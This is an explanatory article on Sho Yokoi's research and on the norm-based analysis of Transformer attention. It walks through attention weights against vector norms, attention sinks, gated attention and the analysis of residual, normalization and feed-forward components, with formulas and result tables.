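# Sho Yokoi on analyzing Transformers through vector norms

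## Sho Yokoi's research and the problem of reading attention

Sho Yokoi is a natural language processing researcher in Japan who studies how the geometry of language models reflects the meaning of words. These models represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Yokoi and various co-authors have repeatedly studied the length of these vectors, including in the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A Transformer mixes information between words through a mechanism called attention. Researchers usually interpret attention through its weights, the proportions in which it mixes the words. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Goro Kobayashi, Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Yokoi and Kentaro Inui showed that the weights are only one of two factors in what attention passes on. The other is the length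 of the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi (2024) presented that paper and two sequels in one talk.

Yokoi studied engineering at Kyoto University and then moved to Tohoku University, where Inui supervised Yokoi's master's degree and doctorate. Yokoi's personal page dates the doctorate to April 2017 through March 2020. KAKEN, the Japanese database of publicly funded research, lists Yokoi as an assistant professor at Tohoku for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and as an associate professor at NINJAL, the national institute for Japanese language and linguistics, for 2025. Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher* also lists Yokoi as an associate professor at the university's Center for Language AI Research. The programme of an August 2026 symposium, posted by the Tohoku NLP Group, includes affiliations with the research institute RIKEN and the graduate university SOKENDAI as well.

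### From text statistics to shapes

The work on vector length rests on a general view that meaning leaves a trace in the statistics of text, and that training turns those statistics into shapes inside the model. Yokoi (2024), in *「確率的なオウム」にできること、またそれがなぜできるのかについて*, a talk on what "stochastic parrots" can do and why, explained this with the regional word *hirokko*. One sentence mentions hirokko dressed with sesame and miso, another mentions people digging it out from under the snow, and a third mentions that it has been a crop in one district of Akita for more than half a century. From these sentences, a reader who has never seen the word can tell roughly what it is without a definition. Linguists have held since the 1950s that words with similar surroundings have similar meanings, and a language model has little else to learn from. It is trained to predict the next word over an enormous amount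 of text. In geometric terms, Yokoi said, this training pulls the vector for the text so far and the vector for the next word toward each other.

A slide in the same talk matches kinds of meaning with kinds of text statistics and kinds of shape. It matches a word's strength of meaning (*the* has very little) with how lopsided the mix of words around it is, and with the length of its vector. It matches the influence of context on a word's sense with the degree of "mixing" in the embedding space, where the vectors lie, but has a question mark in place of the text statistic. So in mid-2024 Yokoi could point to work that measures mixing inside the model, but did not yet name the property of text that produces it.

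Yokoi had set out the puzzle about length some years before, in a project on the shape of embedding spaces that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded from November 2020 to March 2023. According to Yokoi's final report, *言葉が埋め込まれた空間の形と言葉の意味の接続*, the project started from the finding that adding up the vectors of a sentence's words gives a good vector for the sentence. Long vectors count for more than short ones in a sum, so length must reflect importance of some kind, but nobody knew why, or what "importance" meant. The project's answer, for one common type of word vector, was that length is related to how much a word changes the mix of words around it. In *研究課題別事後評価結果*, JST's assessors credited the project with a large contribution and added that many questions remained open.

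The "parrots" of the 2024 title come from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued that a language model imitates human speech with no intention to communicate and no model of the world. Yokoi did not dispute the label in that talk, but asked why parrots work so well. Part of the answer was that repeated exposure to similar usage can produce categories. A person who meets the invented word *blick* after *the* takes it for a noun, and Yokoi considered language models reasonably good at this sort of abstraction. Yokoi took a second example from Michael Hahn and Navin Goyal and presented it as a hypothesis. Text is full of parallel constructions, such as lists of countries with their capitals, and a model trained on enough of them may learn the relation itself. It can then continue "Japan → Tokyo, Ghana →" with "Accra".

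Yokoi contrasted these successes with what the talk calls frequency bias. The evidence is a 2023 test by Thomas McCoy and colleagues using the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 8 takes the same procedure as undoing a shift of 13, but the models failed badly at 8 while decoding shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which turn up in web text, tolerably well. They also did better when the hidden message was a natural sentence than when it was an odd one. Yokoi concluded that language models seem to do something quite different from thinking a problem through, and wondered in an aside whether the same might be true of people. The scores come from 2023 models and are little guide to how current ones perform, but one can still argue the same way, by looking for the cause of a model's behaviour in how often things appear in its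 training text.

A year later, Yokoi defended language models more firmly against the criticism that they are parrots. In *コーパスを丸呑みしたモデルから言語の何がわかるか* (2025), a talk at NINJAL on what models trained on whole corpora can teach us about language, Yokoi called the criticism natural but replied that the models had achieved several levels of abstraction from experience alone. Yokoi connected this with older ideas in philosophy and linguistics, including Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use. Yokoi argued that models make such ideas testable because researchers can switch off chosen neurons and see which piece of knowledge disappears, and because continuous spaces are easier to handle mathematically than trees of symbols. Slides from June 2025, *大規模言語モデルを利用したコーパスの意味分析入門*, list whether higher human thought is also mostly pattern matching as one of Yokoi's interests. In January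 2026, Yokoi gave an invited talk titled *"Non-Logical" Capacities of Language Models*.

The current JST grant, which runs from October 2024 to March 2028, funds work on a "geometry of language". According to Tohoku University's summary, the project aims to develop a theory that connects concepts of meaning, the statistics of text and the geometry of a model's internal representations. Its practical goals are to make black-box models easier to interpret and to provide general techniques for adding or removing functions and knowledge in a stable way. The first annual report, *創発的研究支援事業 年次報告書*, gives an example of what such a theory has to handle. *Vivid* and *bright* have similar vectors, and a writer can often swap one for the other. *Biden* and *Trump* are also similar words, but swapping them can turn a true sentence into a false one.

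Yokoi takes no position on AI safety or risk in these talks and grant reports. The 2024 talk lists copyright, threatened jobs and a possible loss of linguistic diversity as social effects but doesn't discuss them further. But Inui (2026), in *Natural Language Understanding Team*, a poster for Inui's group at RIKEN, calls for a mechanistic understanding of generative AI for the sake of safety, fairness and trustworthiness.

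### Tokens, norms and one attention head

A Transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. The token *bank* starts with the same word vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the two vectors differ in later layers because the model has added information from the other tokens in each sentence.

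The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The vector (6, 8) points in the same direction and has norm 10. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its norm by the same number and doesn't change its direction.

Information moves between tokens in the attention heads, of which each layer has several. Take a head that is updating token i. From the vector of token i it computes a query, and from the vector of every token j that it can draw on, a key; both are products of the token's vector with matrices that the model learned in training. The score of token j is the dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up), divided by a constant that keeps the numbers in a workable range:

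s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The head then turns the scores into attention weights, by the formula that *CRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode word order, also gives in its background section:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token i add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

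So far the head has only settled the shares. The material that it shares out comes from a separate computation, in which two more learned matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, turn each token's vector x into a transformed vector

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

with b_V a learned constant vector. The output of the head for token i is the weighted sum

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

In BERT, a 2018 Google model that many of the papers in this area analyze, j runs over the whole input. In a model that writes text from left to right, j runs only over the current token and the ones before it. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads and passes the result to its other parts.

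Nothing in the score formula depends on word order as such, so a model has to supply positions some other way. Many recent models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. If R stands for the rotation that belongs to one step, the score of a query at position s and a key at position t rests on

(Rˢq) · (Rᵗk) = q · (Rᵗ⁻ˢk)

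and the right-hand side contains only the distance t − s. Hence the usual description, which *LeRoPE* (2026) repeats, that RoPE depends on relative offset and not on absolute position. Yui Oka, Kyosuke Nishida and Yokoi reject the label in the title of a position paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, *RoPE Is Not a Proper Relative Position Embedding*, which the Tohoku NLP Group announced in September. RoPE acts on queries and keys, so within a head it bears on how the weights α come about. It leaves f(x) untouched, and a rotation never changes a vector's norm.

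For an input of n tokens, the weights of one head form an n × n grid, with a row for each token the head updates and a column for each token it draws on. Shading the cells by α gives the familiar attention heat map. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single sentence yields 144 heat maps. They are appealing because the model already computes the weights, the weights in each row sum to 1, and a dark cell in the row for *she* and the column for *Marie* looks like evidence that the model has linked the pronoun to the name.

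Reading the map that way requires two inferences. The first is that a token with a large weight, shown as a dark cell, contributed a lot to the updated vector y_i. The second is that a token that contributed a lot to y_i mattered to the model's output.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed that attention weights explain a model's output in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained networks with an attention layer on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, then tested the weights in two ways. First, they compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They reasoned that these should agree if attention explains the prediction. The agreement was mostly weak for the recurrent networks at the centre of the study, which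 read a text word by word and carry a running state along. Second, they shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. They argued that a heat map highlighting one set of words can hardly be the reason for a prediction if a map highlighting quite different words goes with the same prediction.

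Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights invented for a single sentence might not be ones that any trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. But when they put the weights into a much simpler network that processes each word without its context, the original weights helped it and the adversarial ones did poorly, so the original weights had captured something real about the words. They also replaced attention with equal weights for all words, and on some of the data sets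 accuracy barely dropped. The models barely needed attention for those tasks, so its failure to explain their predictions there proves little.

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. Anyone who wants the one true account of why a model gave its answer has reason to worry, because different attention weights can produce the same answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. On the narrower question of evidence, their reply seems stronger because they test weights that a model could actually learn.

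The main experiments in the dispute used recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output, so their results do not transfer directly to a Transformer, where attention operates in every layer. Both sides also focused on α and gave much less scrutiny to the assumption that a large weight means a large contribution. The sum for y_i shows the problem with this assumption, because each α_ij multiplies a vector f(x_j), and those vectors can differ in length.

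## Attention weights against vector norms in BERT and a translation model

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the order in which a head does its arithmetic. In the usual description, the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, v(x) = x W_V + b_V, before it multiplies by the output matrix:

y_i = (Σ_j α_ij v(x_j)) W_O

In this order the tokens have already merged into one vector before the last step. But matrix multiplication is linear, so multiplying a sum by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each term by W_O and adding up afterwards:

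y_i = Σ_j α_ij v(x_j) W_O = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

This is the sum of transformed vectors given earlier. Since α is never negative, the length of each vector in it is

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Kobayashi and colleagues call the study of α alone weight-based analysis and the study of this product norm-based analysis. The two rank tokens in the same order whenever all the transformed vectors f(x_j) are equally long. When the lengths differ, they can disagree completely, as in this made-up head with three tokens:

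| Token | α | ‖f(x)‖ | α‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |

In a heat map of α, the first token would be by far the darkest cell, but it adds the shortest vector of the three. The third token has less than a third of the first token's weight but adds a vector about 14 times as long. The same method works for a whole layer by summing a token's weighted vectors over all the heads and taking the length of the total. Length leaves out direction, which later work took up.

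### What BERT collects from its separator tokens

This matters in practice only if ‖f(x)‖ varies enough in a trained model. Kobayashi and colleagues measured it in the smaller standard BERT, which has 144 heads, on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Each sequence consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, and the average length was 122 tokens. Within a head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was on average 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, ‖f(x)‖ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, and even in the least variable it ranged from 1.35 to 6.15.

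Most of this spread comes from the head's own matrices. The vectors x that enter a head vary in length by only about 12%, probably because BERT rescales them at the end of every layer. But in the heads the team sampled, the transformation f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. Training can therefore make a head shorten the vectors of some kinds of token and lengthen those of others.

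The 992 sequences came from Kevin Clark and colleagues, who had used attention weights to study the same model in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). BERT's input contains special tokens as markers, with [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] often received very large weights, but that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. They suggested that a head gives [SEP] large weights when the input contains nothing relevant to its function. The head's weights must still add up to 1, so they go to [SEP], which is in every input. They called this a "no-op" (no operation).

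The weights alone can't establish that reading, because a head with most of its weight on [SEP] would add a large vector to every token if f(x) for [SEP] had ordinary length. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it is short. Special tokens, periods and commas dominated many layers when measured by α, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but their contribution was generally small when measured by ‖αf(x)‖.

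The two factors, α and ‖f(x)‖, also tended to offset each other. Spearman rank correlation runs from 1, when two quantities rank items identically, to −1, when they rank them in opposite order. The correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. So when [SEP] got a larger weight, its vector was usually shorter, while for ordinary words the two were nearly unrelated. This supports the no-op reading by supplying the mechanism it lacked. The evidence is still correlational, because the 2020 experiments measured the vectors without changing them.

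Periods, commas and special tokens are all very frequent, so the team asked whether BERT shortens the vectors of frequent words in general. They reconstructed BERT's training text to count words, ranked the words from most to least frequent, and averaged α and ‖f(x)‖ for each token over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖ and only 0.06 with α, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors but hardly larger weights. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT discounts frequent words through f(x) and not through α. That is slightly too strong, because without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation with α rises to 0.28, though the correlation with ‖f(x)‖ stays high at 0.69. Yokoi later used word embeddings to study why rarer words have longer vectors.

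### Word alignment in a translation model

In translation, unlike in BERT, there is a reference for what attention ought to show. A bilingual person can mark which words correspond in a German sentence and its English translation, and we can check whether the model's attention finds the same pairs. Three papers from 2019 had tried this with the attention weights of Transformers and got noisy alignments.

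Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer on the proceedings of the European Parliament. Its encoder processes the German sentence, and its decoder writes the English one word by word, using attention to draw on the encoder's vectors. During the test, they fed the decoder the correct English words so that its translation mistakes would not interfere. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest α or the largest ‖αf(x)‖, depending on the method, and compared the pairs with a hand-made alignment.

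The measure was the alignment error rate, which Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. Annotators mark some links between words as sure (S) and a wider set, which includes the sure ones, as possible (P). If A is the set of links that a method extracts,

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count links. A method that finds every sure link and nothing outside the possible ones scores 0. If the annotators mark ten links, all of them sure, and a method returns ten links of which seven are right, the rate is 1 − 14/20, or 30%.

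There are two ways to say which English word the decoder is dealing with. Suppose it has just taken in "a" and is about to write "student". Early layers of this model mostly attend to *ein*, the German for the word that has come in, and later layers to *Schüler*, the German for the word that is about to go out. One can therefore match the German word to the decoder's output word, or to its input word. The team tried both, and averaged the error rates (in percent) over five training runs:

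| Layer used | Output word, by α | Output word, by norm | Input word, by α | Input word, by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Layer with the largest norms | – | 83.0 | – | 25.0 |

Norms gave better results than weights in every comparison. The reason was much the same as in BERT. The end-of-sentence marker received large weights but had a short transformed vector, so the norm-based alignments no longer paired English words with it. The best norm-based result, 25.0, falls between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

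In the best layers, though, switching from output to input words lowered the error more than switching from weights to norms. Using input words lowered it by 17.9 points with weights and 16.4 with norms, while using norms lowered it by 6.3 points with output words and 4.8 with input words. So much of the noise that earlier work had found in attention weights came from comparing them with the wrong English word. The 4.8-point gain is also uncertain, because the weight-based error with input words had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over the five runs. The gain was larger in a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, where norms cut the error with input words from 38.7 to 26.3.

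The "best layer" figure is flattering, because finding that layer requires the hand-made alignment one is trying to do without. The last row of the table avoids this by using the layer whose weighted vectors are longest on average. This rule picked the best layer with input words, but with output words it gave an error of 83.0, worse than the average layer. Kobayashi and colleagues left this difference to future work.

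Part of this result follows from the set-up. The length of a layer's vectors does not depend on which English word they are compared with, so the rule chose the same early layer both times. That layer tracks the input word, so scoring it against the output word is off by one word. It remains unexplained why this layer has longer vectors than the later layers that track the output word. Until that is explained, a large norm shows that a layer is collecting a lot from the German sentence, but not what the layer uses it for.

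### Attention sinks in later models

BERT and this translation model are small and old by now. Most current language models have no [SEP], but they have something similar. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of what the token is. Work on sinks usually measures the value vector v(x), before the output matrix is applied. v(x) is closely related to f(x) but not identical.

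Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the same cancellation in Meta's LLaMA3-8B. In 99% of its heads, the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average, but its value vectors were far shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which produced high attention scores. Such sinks appeared even on random strings of tokens and in a model with only 14 million parameters. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites short value vectors for sinks in BERT, in image models and in the LLaMA and OLMo language models, and says the cause of the shortening is still unclear.

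Two short arguments connect these lengths with doing nothing. The first, in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), is that a weighted sum of vectors can't be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths. If most of the weight goes to very short vectors, the head's output is short, and the token that it updates stays almost as it was. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove roughly the reverse. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink s, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

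‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 90% of the weight and the output is zero, the sink's vector can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of V, the length of the longest vector. A head that concentrates its attention on the sink and still outputs zero must therefore have a short vector there.

Not every sink works like this. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds that look the same on a heat map. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every part of the image, which they call broadcasting. They also tested what happens when the value vectors are changed, which the 2020 paper had not done. Setting the value vector to zero changed little for the short sinks but a great deal for the broadcasting ones. Replacing a short sink's value vector with an ordinary one was disruptive,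 as one would expect if the shortness is what lets the head do nothing.

Attention weights and vector norms also diverge in recent models that take both images and text. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, searched ten such models for sinks, pieces of the image that draw at least 100 times an even share of attention without containing what the question is about. In four models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral families, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their pull on attention changed accuracy by at most three points.

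Google's Gemma-4 models were the exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so when the image is large, the question is too far from the start of the text to attend to the usual sink there. In those layers, a few image sinks took 62% to 80% of the attention within the image, had value vectors of ordinary length, and dominated the output. This difference from the other models is visible in the norms but would not be visible in a heat map.

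Zhang and colleagues' figures also complicate the idea that a sink passes on nothing. In the seven models outside the Gemma family, the sink in the text had a contribution 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the whole output at the layer they measured. Such a ratio can be high because the output is small, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, have direct evidence that the sink's short vector has an effect. When they shrank it step by step to zero in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model's predictions of text got steadily worse. They found that the sink's vector tends to point slightly against those of the other tokens, and proposed that it cancels the small contributions that leak in from many tokens with tiny weights. If so, the sink still helps a head do nothing, but it plays a more active part than Clark and colleagues had imagined.

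### Designs that let a head do nothing

Kobayashi and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that, since BERT's attention can collect almost no information only by relying on [SEP], designers could build an attention mechanism that does so without such a token. Several later designs do this, though their designers were mostly working on other problems, such as extreme values inside models and unstable training.

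*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a gate after the weighted sum. The model uses the vector of the token being updated to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the head's result, then multiplies the entry by that number. When these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attended to. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model predicted text slightly better than the version without gates.

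The less successful variants are the best evidence that attention sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing. When Qiu and colleagues limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token received 45.1% of the attention. When they gated the value vectors instead, it received 29.7%. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, so it can't block that token for one query and let it through for another.

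Another approach is to drop the rule that the weights must add up to 1, a rule that forces a head to put its attention somewhere. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters in which each weight is computed separately, and no sinks appeared. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) keeps the rule but adds a place for unused attention, called a phantom. In an ordinary model with 124 million parameters, the value vector at the first position was 0.42 times as long as those at later positions. With a phantom, its length stayed normal, and one such model put 53% of its attention on the phantom. This is close to what we would expect from the 2020 suggestion, since a model with another way to abstain doesn't need to shorten a real token's vector.

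Gates don't make attention maps easy to read, however. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gating removed the no-op sinks that they could detect, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A gate also changes the sum that norm-based analysis relies on. If g_i is the vector of gate values for token i, and ⊙ stands for multiplying entry by entry, token j now adds

α_ij (g_i ⊙ v(x_j)) W_O

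In a gated model, α and ‖f(x)‖ can both be large while the head adds almost nothing, because the gate is closed. The 2020 method therefore has to include g_i before taking the norm when it is applied to such a model.

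## Extending the analysis to the rest of the Transformer

The 2020 analysis ends at the output of attention, but a layer does several more things to a token's vector before passing it on. In BERT, the layer first adds the token's old vector to whatever attention has collected. This is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward. The layer then rescales the sum by layer normalization. If m(y) is the mean of the entries of y and s(y) their standard deviation,

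LN(y) = ((y − m(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

where γ and β are vectors that the model learned in training. Next comes the feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately:

FF(z) = φ(z W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The activation function φ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones toward zero. A second residual connection and a second normalization follow. GPT-2 has the same components but normalizes before attention and before the feed-forward block instead of after them.

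### How much of its old vector a token keeps

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm-based method to the first residual connection and the first normalization. The residual connection is easy to include, because it only adds one more vector to the sum:

y = x_i + Σ_j Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)

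where h runs over the heads of the layer. Normalization looks harder, since it divides by a number that depends on the whole sum. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can centre each vector u in the sum separately, divide it by the common s(y) and multiply it by γ:

N(u) = ((u − m(u)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

Adding up these pieces and β gives exactly LN(y). Kobayashi and colleagues then sorted the pieces into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, which includes any attention it pays to itself:

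context_i = N(Σ_{j≠i} Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j))

own_i = N(x_i + Σ_h α_ii^h f^h(x_i))

They left out β, which comes from no token. The mixing ratio is the share of the context part in the two lengths:

r_i = ‖context_i‖ / (‖context_i‖ + ‖own_i‖)

If the context part has length 1 and the token's own part has length 4, the ratio is 20%. Both parts are divided by the same s(y), which cancels, so normalization can change the ratio only through the centring and γ.

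The team computed the ratio for 32 versions of BERT and its relative RoBERTa. These are the averages, in percent, for the standard-size models on the Wikipedia sequences used in the 2020 paper:

| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by norms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention by weights, residual connection assumed equal to it | 48.6 | 47.9 |
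| Attention and residual connection, by norms | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Attention, residual connection and normalization, by norms | 18.8 | 16.2 |

A token's old vector, which the residual connection carries forward, is much longer than the vector that attention adds to it. An attention map leaves out the residual connection, so on its own it suggests that the new vector comes almost entirely from other tokens. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema allowed for the connection in 2020, but they assumed that it counted for as much as attention. One reason for the difference in length is that f tends to shrink vectors in the larger models. By the team's rough estimate, it multiplies the length of a random vector by 0.88 in standard BERT and 0.80 in BERT-large. In the smallest version, BERT-tiny, f stretches vectors, and the ratio is 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large. The other reason, found in 2020, is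 that the heads give much of their weight to tokens with short transformed vectors, such as [SEP].

The mixing ratio varies in ways that fit BERT's training, in which the model predicts hidden words. In the middle and later layers, the marker that replaces a hidden word had a ratio of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. We would expect this, because the marker's own vector contains little information about the missing word. Frequent words also mixed in more context than rare ones (the correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio was −0.54). This trend was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in the smaller models.

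Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the low ratios explain why other researchers could replace the learned attention patterns of many heads with uniform ones with almost no loss in performance. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. BERT's final vectors can still contain a lot of context despite the low ratios. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) objected that the vector carried by the residual connection comes from earlier layers and already contains context. The ratio counts all of that vector as the token's own. If a token kept about 81% of its vector in each of 12 layers, simply multiplying these shares would mean that only about 8% of the final vector came from the original token.

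### What the feed-forward block strengthens

The feed-forward block handles one token at a time, so it can't move information between tokens. But the vector it receives already combines information from several tokens, and the block can strengthen some tokens' contributions and weaken others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this effect in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 (NLP Colloquium, 2024).

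The obstacle is the activation function φ. Suppose one token contributes 3 to the input of a neuron and another contributes −2, and φ replaces negative numbers with 0. The neuron's input is 1, and so is its output. Applying φ to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues solved this with integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues. It scales all the inputs up together from zero to their actual values and credits each input with its part of the change in the output along the way. For a neuron with contributions u₁, …, u_n that add up to S, where S is not 0 and φ(0) = 0, the integral has a simple solution:

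credit_j = u_j ∫₀¹ φ′(tS) dt = u_j · φ(S) / S

Each token gets the same share of the neuron's output as it has of the neuron's input. In the example the credits are 3 and −2, which do add up to 1. The mixture of tokens still changes, because φ(S)/S differs between neurons. A token that contributes mainly to neurons with negative totals loses most of its influence. Each token's credits across all neurons form a vector. After this vector is multiplied by W₂, its length can go into an attention map as before. Shapley values, another way of dividing credit, gave similar results on a tiny BERT and ten short inputs but took far longer to compute.

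The team compared the maps before and after each component in 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa and in two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means the order of the cells stayed the same. The feed-forward block changed the map by 0.21 on average in standard BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, with the largest changes in a few layers.

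They subtracted the earlier map from the later one to find which pairs of tokens gained. In BERT's first layer, the block strengthened the contribution of *soap* to *opera* and of *trans* to *cend*, the two pieces of *transcend*. In GPT-2's third layer, it strengthened that of *rather* to *than*. In BERT's eleventh layer, repeated words, such as two occurrences of *highway* in the same text, were among the pairs that gained most. Co-occurrence alone does not explain the pattern, since the gain had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 with how strongly two tokens tend to appear together on Wikipedia. The evidence for particular linguistic types is weaker, because one of the authors sorted the top 50 pairs per layer by hand, into categories chosen after a first look at the data, and the top pairs in GPT-2's last layer include *operational* with *not* and *degrees* with *having*.

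The residual connection and normalization that follow undo much of this effect. In most layers the vector carried by the residual connection was more than twice as long as the feed-forward block's output, so adding it moved the map back toward its earlier state. Normalization moved it back further, because γ tended to be small in the few entries where the block's output had extreme values. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest γ, the block's average effect on the map dropped to 0.09 in BERT, less than half its earlier value, and almost vanished in GPT-2 (0.02).

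They concluded that the components partly cancel each other's effects and that the design may be redundant. However, a norm squares every entry, so a few extreme ones can dominate it. If the model shrinks those entries before using them, some of the change measured right after the feed-forward block may reflect the choice of norm more than the information passed on.

### Word frequency in the prediction head

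After the last layer, a model has to turn a vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The part that does this is the prediction head. In GPT-2 it normalizes the vector once more and takes the dot product with each word's embedding w, which gives the word's score:

score(w) = LN(x) · w = (LN(x) − β) · w + β · w

The last term gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this term favours frequent words. In the smallest GPT-2, its correlation with word frequency was 0.78.

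They then removed β and measured the KL divergence (0 for identical distributions) between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest. Removing β from BERT had a similar effect (0.20 to 0.39 in the standard version). So β helps the models assign higher probabilities to common words, though the larger GPT-2 models evidently have other ways to do this.

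Weakening β, by multiplying it by a number λ below 1, made the generated text more varied. The table gives the diversity of word sequences, a score from 0 to 1 for resemblance to human text (MAUVE), and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human text better:

| GPT-2 version | λ | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| Small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
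| Large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| Large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| XL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| XL | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |

The two larger models' output became slightly more varied with almost no loss of quality, while the small model's output deteriorated badly. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to large models predicting rare words well enough to use more of them. Setting λ too low produced more proper names, more repetition and ungrammatical sentences. The practical gain is small, but the experiment shows how changing part of the model affects its output, which the attention maps do not.

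### Long vectors that cancel

The prediction head also shows the main weakness of measuring contributions by length. A vector changes a word's score only through its dot product with w, so a long vector at right angles to w has no effect on that score. Length can also mislead inside a layer, because the vectors that a head adds up can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

For example, the weighted vectors A = (4, 0), B = (−3, 0) and C = (0, 2) sum to (1, 2). By length, A contributes most and C least. But A and B mostly cancel, leaving (1, 0), which is half as long as C. If the next matrix multiplies the first entry by zero, only C has any effect.

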